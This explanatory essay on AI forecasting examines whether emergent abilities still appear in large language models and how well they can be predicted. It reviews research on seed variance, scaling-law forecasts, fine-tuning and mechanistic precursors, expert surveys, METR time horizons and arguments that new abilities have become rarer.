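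Training runs can also reach similar benchmark scores while getting different questions right. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released most of the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues later studied. They found only two outliers in accuracy among 50 runs, both with sudden spikes in training loss. But models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

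Larger models generally seem to vary less between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of Pythia models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more similar across seeds, but the smallest models' did not. Predictions of rare words, however, differed more at the end of training than at the beginning. If the same holds at larger scales, frontier models trained from different seeds may be very similar in common skills but still differ in skills that depend on rare material.

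Luck may affect when abilities appear more than it affects their order. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports training models of six sizes with three seeds each. The time at which the models learned hard tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but they always learned the easy tasks first.

Post-training also adds randomness. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model several times and finding that results varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or training recipe. This matters for later models because their developers have put more effort into post-training.

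Scores can vary even when the model doesn't change, because most models choose their words partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports results from nine models tested 20 times each. The standard deviations of their scores ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points, and scores varied most on small mathematics tests, one of which had only 30 questions. Repeating the test takes far less computation than repeating the training, so it is a sensible first step when a jump is suspected to come from a lucky training run.

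### How much one release can show

Developers don't train a frontier model ten times to see how much the results vary, so a single pair of releases is weak evidence about the effect of scale. Suppose an ability is missing from one model and present in its larger successor. If scale raised the chance that a training run produces the ability from zero to 100%, this result was certain. If the chance was 50% for both models, the result would still occur one time in four. It is therefore only four times as likely under the first explanation, and this comparison ignores any changes in data or training methods.

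The absence of a jump is also weak evidence. If the larger model had a 70% chance of acquiring the ability, it would still lack it in about three training runs in ten. Chance also affects the number of new abilities in a release. If a model has a 50% chance of acquiring each of ten abilities, independently, it could plausibly end up with as few as two or as many as eight. There have been only a handful of major releases since GPT-3.5, so a small change in the count could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 itself might also lack an ability by chance that it would have acquired in another run.

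Luck matters less for the claim that no emergent abilities have appeared since GPT-3.5. If a later model can do something GPT-3.5 could not, it has that ability even if training with a different random seed would not have produced it. But because the seed can matter, forecasters should try to predict both the chance that a training run will succeed and how good a successful run will be.

Releases from different companies can partly substitute for repeated training runs. If scale made no difference and each model independently had a 50% chance of having an ability, there would be a 1 in 256 chance that four companies' smaller models all lacked it and their larger models all had it. A jump that appears at all four companies is therefore unlikely to be luck, though they could all have added similar training data.

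## Could the ability have been predicted?

An ability isn't emergent if smaller models' results showed it was coming, even if four companies' models all gained it at the same scale. A forecast that someone made before seeing the result, with a method others can repeat and an error they can measure, is a better test of whether a jump was predictable than how surprising a graph looks. Claims that nobody could have predicted a jump often rest on the graph.

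Even with such forecasts, it is hard to establish that a jump was unpredictable, because a failed forecast shows only that the method used didn't work, and another might have. One successful method is enough to show that a jump was predictable. If nobody tried to forecast a jump, we don't know whether it was predictable.

Predicting a model's score on an existing test is much easier than predicting which abilities it will have that nobody has thought to test. Nearly all the research is about scores on existing tests.

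### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains some of the best-known early forecasts. The first was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law to the losses of smaller models trained by the same method with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and the final loss was very close.

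OpenAI then forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. For compute *C*, it used the formula

−average of log(pass rate) = *α*·*C*^(−*k*)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and *α* and *k* are constants fitted to the small models. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the others into six groups by difficulty. It recorded its predictions before training finished, using only information from before training began. The report shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group and says the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

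Extrapolating over a factor of 1,000 is impressive, but the formula works only for problems that small models sometimes solve, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts. An emergent ability would most likely have shown up on the 15 hardest problems, for which the report has no forecast.

The average logarithm of the pass rates also doesn't determine the average pass rate, which is the score people usually quote. A model that solves each of two problems 50% of the time has the same average logarithm as one that solves the first every time and the second 25% of the time, but their average pass rates are 50% and 62.5%.

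### A trend that reversed

The same report describes a task, hindsight neglect, on which extrapolation would have failed badly. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model has to decide whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds and the stakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this is harder than it sounds because good bets always win and bad bets always lose in the prompt's worked examples, but in the test question a good bet loses or a bad bet wins.

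Suppose someone took a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20, and won. It was still a bad bet, because the expected loss was $88. A model that has learned from the examples that a bet is good if it wins will get this wrong.

Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on this task until GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster who extended the earlier results would have predicted a further decline, so the reversal is stronger evidence of unpredictability than a score that rose faster than expected. But *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), which OpenAI cites, had reported something similar a few months earlier, so a well-informed forecaster had some reason to doubt that the decline would continue.

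It is less clear whether GPT-4 had gained a new ability. The worked examples are misleading, so a smaller model might have judged the bets correctly with a different prompt. In that case, GPT-4 did better because the examples didn't mislead it. OpenAI also didn't disclose GPT-4's size, compute or training data, so outsiders can't tell whether scale caused the change.

Inverse scaling still occurs in newer models, though whether it appears can depend on the scoring rule. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had models forecast quantities that grow faster and faster but might suddenly change course, as happens in epidemics and financial markets. More capable models made worse forecasts because they raised their high estimates to follow the growth. But when the researchers scored the same forecasts against a single conventional threshold, the more capable models did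 better. Whether someone extrapolating from these results would expect larger models to improve or get worse therefore depends on which score they use.

### Forecasting one test from others

OpenAI could afford to train a series of small models for its forecast, but most researchers can't. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses 77 existing base models from 21 families. Models that do well on one common benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few numbers can summarize most of the differences between them. The paper computes these numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that vary most between models. One combination accounts for nearly 80% of the variation, and three together account for about 97%.

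Within each family, the main summary score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much compute they needed to reach the same score. To forecast a model's error rate on a harder task, Ruan and colleagues used

error rate ≈ *h*·*σ*(*β*·*S* + *α*)

where *S* is the model's three summary scores, *β* and *α* are fitted to the weaker models, and *σ* is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant *h* is the highest possible error rate, and it was 1 in most cases.

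Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the equation to 47 models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested it on 30 models with more. They tried four tasks from the 2022 catalogue: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter because many of the weaker models were already close to perfect. The forecasts were accurate on all four tasks, and much better than forecasts from compute alone. They also published their fitted equations in May 2024 and found that September that the forecasts were still accurate for 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

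The main limitation is that someone has to train the new model and test it on the standard benchmarks before using the equation. Ruan and colleagues later clarified that their predictions start from benchmark scores, not compute. A developer can't use the method to predict an untrained model's abilities without also predicting its summary scores, which adds another source of error. But the method does show that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly as compute increases follow a smooth curve when plotted against general ability.

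Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on two collections of agent tasks, which is relevant to Ruthenis's argument about agency. They used weaker models' results on those tasks and GPT-4's scores on ordinary benchmarks. The predictions were accurate and relied heavily on programming scores. On this evidence, GPT-4's improvement as an agent was real but not emergent. However, the evidence is thin, because they tested the predictions on only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one collection and only GPT-4 for the other.

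A later comparison by other researchers supports the general approach. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) tested three methods on 19 groups of questions left out of the fitting. Forecasts based on model size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 1.16 for the paper's own method of estimating capabilities.

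### Finding the turning point by fine-tuning

Observational scaling laws need at least a few weak models that do slightly better than chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addresses the harder case in which every available model still scores at chance. Fine-tuning on more task examples makes scores begin to rise at a smaller scale, an effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found. Snell and colleagues measured this shift for different numbers of examples and used it to estimate the scale at which scores would begin to rise without fine-tuning.

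They measured scale by pre-training loss *L*, and described the scores with

score = *A*·max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

Here *B* is roughly the score for guessing, *E* is the loss at which scores begin to rise, and *A* is how fast they rise after that. Fine-tuning on *D* examples changes *E* according to

*E*(*D*) = *k*·(log *D*)^*α* + *C*

where *k*, *α* and *C* are constants. After fitting both equations to the fine-tuned models, they set *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt. The resulting *E* is the forecast.

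Snell and colleagues tested the method on copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model saved during training. These copies scored at chance on all four tests, apart from a few that scored under 3% on GSM8K. The researchers then used versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters to find where scores actually began to rise. All four forecasts of that point were within 0.1 nats of the true value (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). To find out how early a forecast could succeed, they repeated the test after removing the best of the 3-billion-parameter copies, a few at a time.

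| Test | Content | Compute at the true turning point, relative to the best model used in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

These are the earliest successes, and on GSM8K a later attempt with more compute narrowly failed. Some well-known models also differ in compute by more than a factor of 4.3. PaLM, for example, used about eight times as much as GPT-3, so this method could not have predicted PaLM's success on Word in Context after GPT-3 had failed.

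Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters and solved only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test, on its first try. They predicted that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta continued to scale up on the same data.

The APPS forecast also shows that 0.1 nats can be a large error. The predicted turning point was 0.15 nats below the 70-billion-parameter model's loss, which corresponds to more than four times as many parameters. At that scale, a forecast off by 0.1 nats would miss the right size by a factor of two or three. The errors in the four main tests were often much smaller than 0.1 nats, and loss falls faster with size in small models, so those forecasts were probably better than this comparison suggests.

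In one more practical test of the method, Snell and colleagues correctly predicted that OpenLLaMA's second version, which was trained on different text, would begin to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. They don't know why fine-tuning moves the point where a model begins to improve. It might speed up a change that would have happened anyway, or bring out an ability the model already has.

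*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a related method that gives models hints. Models that fail a question outright may succeed with enough help, so their scores with hints contain information that an ordinary test would miss. The researchers fitted a curve to the smallest models' results with different amounts of help, then compared its predictions with larger models' results without hints. Both methods work only if someone has already chosen the task and has questions or training examples for it.

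### Warning signs inside the network

Another approach is to look inside a model during training for a mechanism that forms before the ability does. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated text. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, so the appearance of that earlier head might predict the induction head's.

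Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The ability to continue repeated text appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The earlier head formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, and models that formed it sooner also acquired the ability sooner (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only about 50 steps' warning.

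Howe used 15 of the models to set a range of 300 steps for the forecast, and the ability appeared within that range in all of the other 15. He then tested the rule, unchanged, on new models. It worked for all ten models with a wider design and for nine of the ten that learned a different artificial language.

The usefulness of the internal signal depends on how much it improves on a simpler forecast. The abilities appeared within a fairly narrow period, so always guessing 6,525 steps would have been off by at most 875. Using the internal signal reduced the error to about 150 steps, a real improvement but over a small range. The advantage could be greater for the models Baherwani and colleagues studied, because the same ability appeared at very different times in models of the same size.

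Howe also tried to make the rule fail. Ten models that could not acquire the ability were trained on a language in which the earlier head was useful for something else. The head formed in all ten, so the rule gave ten false alarms. A stricter rule, which also required a small improvement in the model's behaviour, gave none. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the 975-step delay, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a ratio. The ability appeared after about 1.19 times as many steps as the warning sign. This ratio fitted 80 earlier runs and then predicted five new ones.

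The stricter rule gave no false alarms in 33 models that could not acquire the ability, but that result is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. The paper has a single author, who recorded his predictions in his own public code repository rather than with an independent registry. The paper covers one ability in very small models. That ability was already among the best understood in the field, whereas for most abilities nobody knows what mechanism to look for. Howe says the results don't establish that the method would work for frontier models.

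### Why many scores are hard to predict

Predicting a smooth score doesn't necessarily help with predicting accuracy. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed multiple-choice scores through each step of the calculation. Rylan Schaeffer was also first author of the mirage paper, which shows that a smooth improvement can look sudden. The 2024 paper shows why the sudden-looking score can still be hard to predict.

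A model gets a multiple-choice question right when it gives the correct option a higher probability than any of the wrong ones. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 40%. The model gets the question right if the three wrong options have 20% each, but not if one of them has 50%. Predicting the 40% exactly is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

The researchers tested five model families with up to 13 billion parameters. On ARC's harder science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability was strongly correlated with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When they divided that probability by the total probability of all the answer options, the share of questions with such a strong correlation fell to about 40%, and it was lower still for accuracy. Using the Brier score didn't restore the correlation. Averaging over many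 questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because a change in a wrong option's probability affects accuracy only when that option is close to overtaking the correct one.

This explains well why multiple-choice accuracy is noisy, but the researchers measured correlations and did not make forecasts. Forecasts might improve if forecasters also predicted the probability of each wrong option. These probabilities usually rise with scale, as the correct option's does, but they vary so much that nobody knows whether such predictions would be accurate enough.

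Scores on tests in other formats are often hard to predict too. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Scores on the other 28 fell, changed direction, varied erratically, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

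Small differences between experiments can also change the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of models and improved smoothly in another, even though the two sets shared some of their training text. The experiments differed in model design, prompts and the number of answer options. Another task seemed to have no trend only because the models' losses covered too narrow a range.

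In some cases, the 39% reflects the formula more than the tasks. Scores that rise suddenly can follow an S-shaped curve, which is predictable in principle if some of the models are already past the start of the rise. Scores with no trend may mean that the task is too hard for every model tested. Lourie and colleagues say only that these scaling laws are unreliable under current practice, and that better methods might fix the problem. But their result weakens the common argument that a task will improve smoothly just because the model's loss does.

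Average scores over many tests are easier to predict than scores on single tests, according to the original 46-task study. A low average prediction error can also be misleading about emergence. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's accuracy from its earlier results, and the average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for ordinary S-shaped curves. However, missing a 60-point jump on one of those tasks would add only about 0.9 points to the average. To test for emergence, researchers need the error on each task, especially the largest errors. The same applies to the capability indices in the next section.

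### What experts expected

People can also forecast progress without fitting a curve. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, as well as superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. In a September 2025 paper, it found that both groups had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that the median forecasts were again too low for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive-programming test. The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

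A median forecast doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. A quarter of the superforecasters expected the best model to solve at least 60% of the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030. If a model reaches that score, most of the panel may be surprised, but some forecasters will have expected it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

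These surveys mostly collect predictions about what models will do by a certain year, while emergence is about what they can do at a certain scale. Suppose a forecaster expects a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP to solve half of a set of problems, and expects the first such model in 2030. If a company trains one in 2027 and it solves half of them, the forecaster correctly predicted the ability at that scale but not how soon a company would pay for the training. Better training methods could also make the ability appear earlier than forecast, by reducing the compute needed.

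An ability can surprise experts even if it could have been predicted from the results of smaller models. Emergence depends on whether that prediction fails, regardless of when the larger model comes out. For example, extending the trend on the hindsight neglect task would have given the wrong prediction for GPT-4 whether OpenAI released it in 2023 or 2033. The experts' errors are good evidence that progress on those benchmarks was faster than they expected, which counts against the view that models have barely improved since GPT-3.5, but they are weak evidence that any of the improvement was emergent.

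Expert surveys have one advantage over the other methods because people can forecast an ability that has no scaling curve. In 2025, the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. An early solution could surprise an expert who gave that answer, but only by its date. However, neither outcome would show that a single 60% forecast was wrong, so judging whether experts forecast well would take many such forecasts. Surveys also cover only the questions that someone thought to ask.

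## The case that new abilities have become rarer

Scaling curves and repeated training runs can show whether a particular jump in ability was real and surprising, but people who think emergence has slowed or stopped mostly rely on broader evidence. Their most specific argument is about an ability that never appeared.

### Agency should have appeared by GPT-4

In the comments under *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis argues that GPT-3 was a qualitative advance on GPT-2. If scaling could teach agency, the ability to stay on course through a long task, another step like that should have given GPT-4 at least the beginnings of it, but Ruthenis saw none.

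Ruthenis doubts that GPT-4 had agency that nobody managed to bring out. Asking models to think step by step raised benchmark scores almost immediately, and nobody found a prompt that did the same for agency. AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that ran a model in a loop to pursue a goal, should have been enough to reveal it. Ruthenis suspects that a model can lower its loss more easily by memorizing extra facts than by learning to pursue goals. If so, developers would run out of text and compute before training forced a model to learn agency.

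The argument is useful because it includes a rough estimate of how much scale should have been enough. That estimate is also its weakness, as results on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, show. GPT-3 failed the test after about 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training, and Chinchilla failed it after about 5 × 10²³. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but PaLM passed with the same basic design after 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

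Wei and colleagues compare that model with a smaller PaLM trained on about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the improvement happened within one model family. They also mention a possible early sign: GPT-3 got about 55% on the development questions with several examples in the prompt, but this did not seem to result from scale and did not hold up on the official test. A less than tenfold increase in training compute was enough to disprove a conclusion in 2020 that scaling would never work.

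One late success doesn't mean that every missing ability will turn up. How much GPT-4's failure to show agency should count depends on where people expected the threshold to be. Suppose someone gave a 50% chance, before GPT-4 came out, that scale would eventually produce agency, with the threshold equally likely to lie anywhere in the five orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which covers 1.8 of those five. Seeing no agency in GPT-4 should then lower the 50% to about 39%. If the same person had expected the threshold within two orders of magnitude, the 50% should fall to about 9%. Ruthenis's conclusion depends on something like the second expectation, and the only support for that expectation is the impression that GPT-3 was a big step.

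### What agents could do by 2026

Ruthenis also predicted that training agents with reinforcement learning would give them "fixed-horizon" agency. They could work for slightly longer before losing track, but the compute required would rise steeply, and they would never learn a general method for tasks of any length. The gains would also stay mostly in areas where answers are easy to check.

The best-known measure of this is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

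success rate ≈ *σ*(*β*·(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *β* is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *σ* is an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero. The horizon *h* is therefore the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. It doesn't measure how long the model works.

In its January 2026 table, METR estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR could say only that the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. It considered longer estimates unreliable because the suite had too few tasks of that length.

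*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, updates METR's measurements with much longer tasks. According to figures from The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is nearly 700 times GPT-4's 3.5 minutes. That ratio is approximate because the two numbers come from different sets of tasks, but no plausible correction would make the increase small.

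Ruthenis's description of software agents breaking down on complex codebases no longer holds where the results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that models can often complete very large software tasks of this kind. It predicts that by the end of 2026 they will have an even chance of completing ones that would take a person years or decades, as long as the work doesn't require many new ideas.

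The prediction about areas where answers are hard to check has held up much better. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ruthenis had said that models becoming useful for generating research hypotheses would be a reason to reconsider, and designing an evaluation is similar work.

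Ruthenis also objected that METR's tasks were set in unrealistically clean environments. Ramez Naam makes a similar case with newer data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He argues that tasks a machine can grade tend to be tidier than real work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. An 80% horizon is always shorter than a 50% one, so the levels aren't comparable, but the different success rates don't explain the slower growth as easily. However, these data cover only four months.

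Ruthenis's argument was meant to support the last of the four versions of the claim, that models have gained no new kind of ability. Working on a large codebase without breaking down is the clearest example of an ability that a sceptic named in advance, and models can now do it when the results are easy to check. The argument has not been refuted for work that depends on judgement. However, this progress does not show that agency emerged, because agents may have become far better without surprising anyone who was following the trend. The length of tasks that models could complete grew over several years, and Ruan and colleagues could predict GPT-4's scores on agent tasks from its scores on ordinary benchmarks.

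### Disappointing pre-training runs

In November 2024, The Information and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than the company had hoped. Bloomberg described similar problems at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Ruthenis judged it subtly better than GPT-4, mainly at writing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said in a talk that "pre-training as we know it will end", and many people took him to mean it had already ended, though a commenter under *A Bear Case* points out that he never gave a date.

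GPT-5 did little to ease doubts about progress when it came out in August 2025. The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?* (2025) describes GPT-5's main innovation as a router that chooses which of several models should answer a question, and suggests that this may have been an admission that language models couldn't improve much further. Looking back on 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that many people would agree scaling had reached diminishing returns, and that agents had turned out to be unreliable.

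If pre-training stopped producing large improvements, it probably also produced fewer new abilities. But on the naming scheme that Ruthenis uses, GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's compute, whereas GPT-4 had about 65 times GPT-3's. The later step is only 55% as long on a logarithmic scale, so GPT-4.5 should have seemed like a smaller advance than GPT-4 even if every tenfold increase brought the same number of new abilities. The reports also compare results with what companies had hoped for, and nobody counted abilities before and after.

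Public releases can also lag behind what companies have trained. Another commenter in the same discussion guessed in March 2025 that companies already had reasoning models built on roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and that most held them back because they were too slow and expensive to run on the available chips. GPT-5 wasn't a test of pre-training at the next scale either. Ruthenis had expected OpenAI to use the name for a combination of its existing models instead of one with 100 times GPT-4's compute.

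Later evidence shows that progress continued, though less of it may have come from larger pre-training runs. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it concluded that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It saw no major obstacle to another year of progress, but was not confident in that judgment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

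The way developers replaced disappointing pre-training gains may be a better argument for fewer surprises than the disappointment itself. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. A company that buys thousands of Excel exercises has good reason to expect a model that is better at Excel, although this doesn't rule out emergence. As more abilities come from such projects, a smaller share of them should surprise the people running the projects, but outsiders who don't know about the exercises may be as surprised as ever.

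This evidence fits the second version of the claim, that each tenfold increase in compute brings fewer emergent abilities, at least if compute means pre-training compute. The evidence is not strong, because no one has counted the abilities that emerged with each tenfold increase, and developers no longer disclose the compute figures needed to do so. It does not support the version that no emergent abilities have appeared since GPT-3.5.

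### Steady totals

Overall measures of progress have risen fairly smoothly, whereas one might expect them to be jagged if new abilities kept appearing suddenly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks by estimating a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, so that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the two. The best score on the index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, in December 2024, then to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI puts the recent rate at 14 to 15 points a year. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* similarly describes models becoming slightly more useful every month while opinion swings between excitement and gloom.

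An average across many tests can rise smoothly even when scores on individual tests jump suddenly. For example, if 50 tests all start at zero and ten different ones jump to 80% each year, the average rises by 16 points a year until every test stands at 80% after five years. The average would rise in the same way if every test improved by 16 points a year, so nobody could tell from the average alone whether there had been 50 jumps or none.

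*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to the loss. It proposes that models learn in discrete pieces, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. Predicting text requires some pieces far more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. If the frequency of the *k*th piece is proportional to *k*^(−(*α*+1)), and a model has learned the first *n*, the remaining reducible loss is roughly proportional to *n*^(−*α*). If the number of pieces a model can hold is also proportional to its number of parameters, this gives the familiar power law relating loss to model size.

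For example, suppose that each token requires exactly one skill, and that a share 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of tokens requires the *k*th skill. These shares add up to 1, and skills after the *n*th account for 1/(*n* + 1) of tokens. A model's loss is 1 on a token whose skill it lacks and 0 on any other. The smallest model in the table has room for ten skills.

| Relative size | Skills learned | Extra loss per token | How often text needs the last skill learned |
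|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.091 | Once in 110 tokens |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0099 | Once in 10,100 tokens |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.0010 | Once in about a million tokens |

The extra loss falls by about a factor of ten at each step, which makes an almost straight line on logarithmic axes. Yet the model gained each skill abruptly, adding 90 skills with the first tenfold increase in size and 900 with the second. Real language models' loss falls much more slowly than in this example, but the relation between a smooth total loss and sudden gains in individual skills is the same.

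The example also suggests why progress could feel slower even as new skills appear more often. Each skill in the second batch is so rarely needed that an ordinary user might never notice it. Someone judging GPT-4 by everyday conversation would then see only a better GPT-3.5, even if it had gained many new skills. Skills that text rarely requires can still be important, as research mathematics is.

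This argument depends on a hypothesis that Michaud and colleagues showed works in small networks trained on many artificial tasks at once. Each task's loss dropped abruptly, while the total loss followed a power law. In language models, they found that loss fell sharply on some tokens as models grew and gradually on others, perhaps because predicting the latter draws on several pieces of knowledge. These results are suggestive, but nobody has listed the quanta in a large model. A piece of knowledge that a model acquires suddenly also might not be an emergent ability, since it could be too small to matter or easy to predict.

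The steady totals therefore suggest that forecasters can predict the overall level of progress fairly well. They don't support the third version of the claim, that fewer abilities emerge each year. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. If each new ability added a fixed number of points, that would mean more abilities were emerging per year. There is no reason to assume this, because a point doesn't correspond to a set number of abilities, but the trend provides no evidence that fewer are emerging.

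Even the smoothness depends on which models people include. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. With Anthropic's unreleased models added, the data look more like a general acceleration. According to Infobae, METR also warns that the index behind its Anthropic estimate covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

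METR's time horizon has the same limitation as the index, because it summarizes many tasks in one fitted number. If a model went from always failing one task to always completing it, the horizon would barely move. Until the November update, the measure also had a ceiling, above which METR could say only "at least 16 hours", so neither a jump beyond that point nor a halt would have been visible. Counting jumps with these data requires the results for each task and some estimate, based on earlier models, of what to expect.

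### Fewer tasks left to jump

The last argument is that the old tests will show few new jumps, if any. A task can go from chance to well above chance only once, and models have already done so on most of the tasks from the 2022 catalogue. GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, so later models could gain at most 14 percentage points.

That is true, but it would be true no matter how good models were at acquiring abilities. Suppose models perform at chance on 100 tasks, and each tenfold increase in compute makes performance jump on 30% of the remaining ones.

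| Tenfold increase | Tasks still at chance before it | New jumps | Share of remaining tasks that jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Second | 70 | 21 | 30% |
| Third | 49 | 15 | 30% |
| Fourth | 34 | 10 | 30% |

The number of jumps falls by two thirds even though scale is as effective as before. Dividing the number of jumps by the number of tasks that have not yet jumped corrects for this, but only if those tasks are equally hard. If half of the 100 tasks have a 50% chance of jumping each time and the other half have a 10% chance, the share of remaining tasks that jump falls from 30% to 24% and then to 19%, because the easier tasks tend to jump first. Jumps should therefore become rarer on a fixed list of tasks, and such a decline supports the second and third versions of the claim only for the tasks on that list.

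Other tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement. Marcus reports that by the end of 2025 the best system had solved at most four, and possibly none, of the tasks he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet on AI progress. In the comments on *A Bear Case*, one reader challenged sceptics to write a benchmark that models wouldn't soon master, saying that people kept trying and failing. Another replied that benchmark designers favour short tasks with answers that are easy to check, which are the tasks developers can train for. This commenter suggested harder ones, such as playing unfamiliar games against average people, finding and completing jobs on freelance websites, or earning a degree from a remote university.

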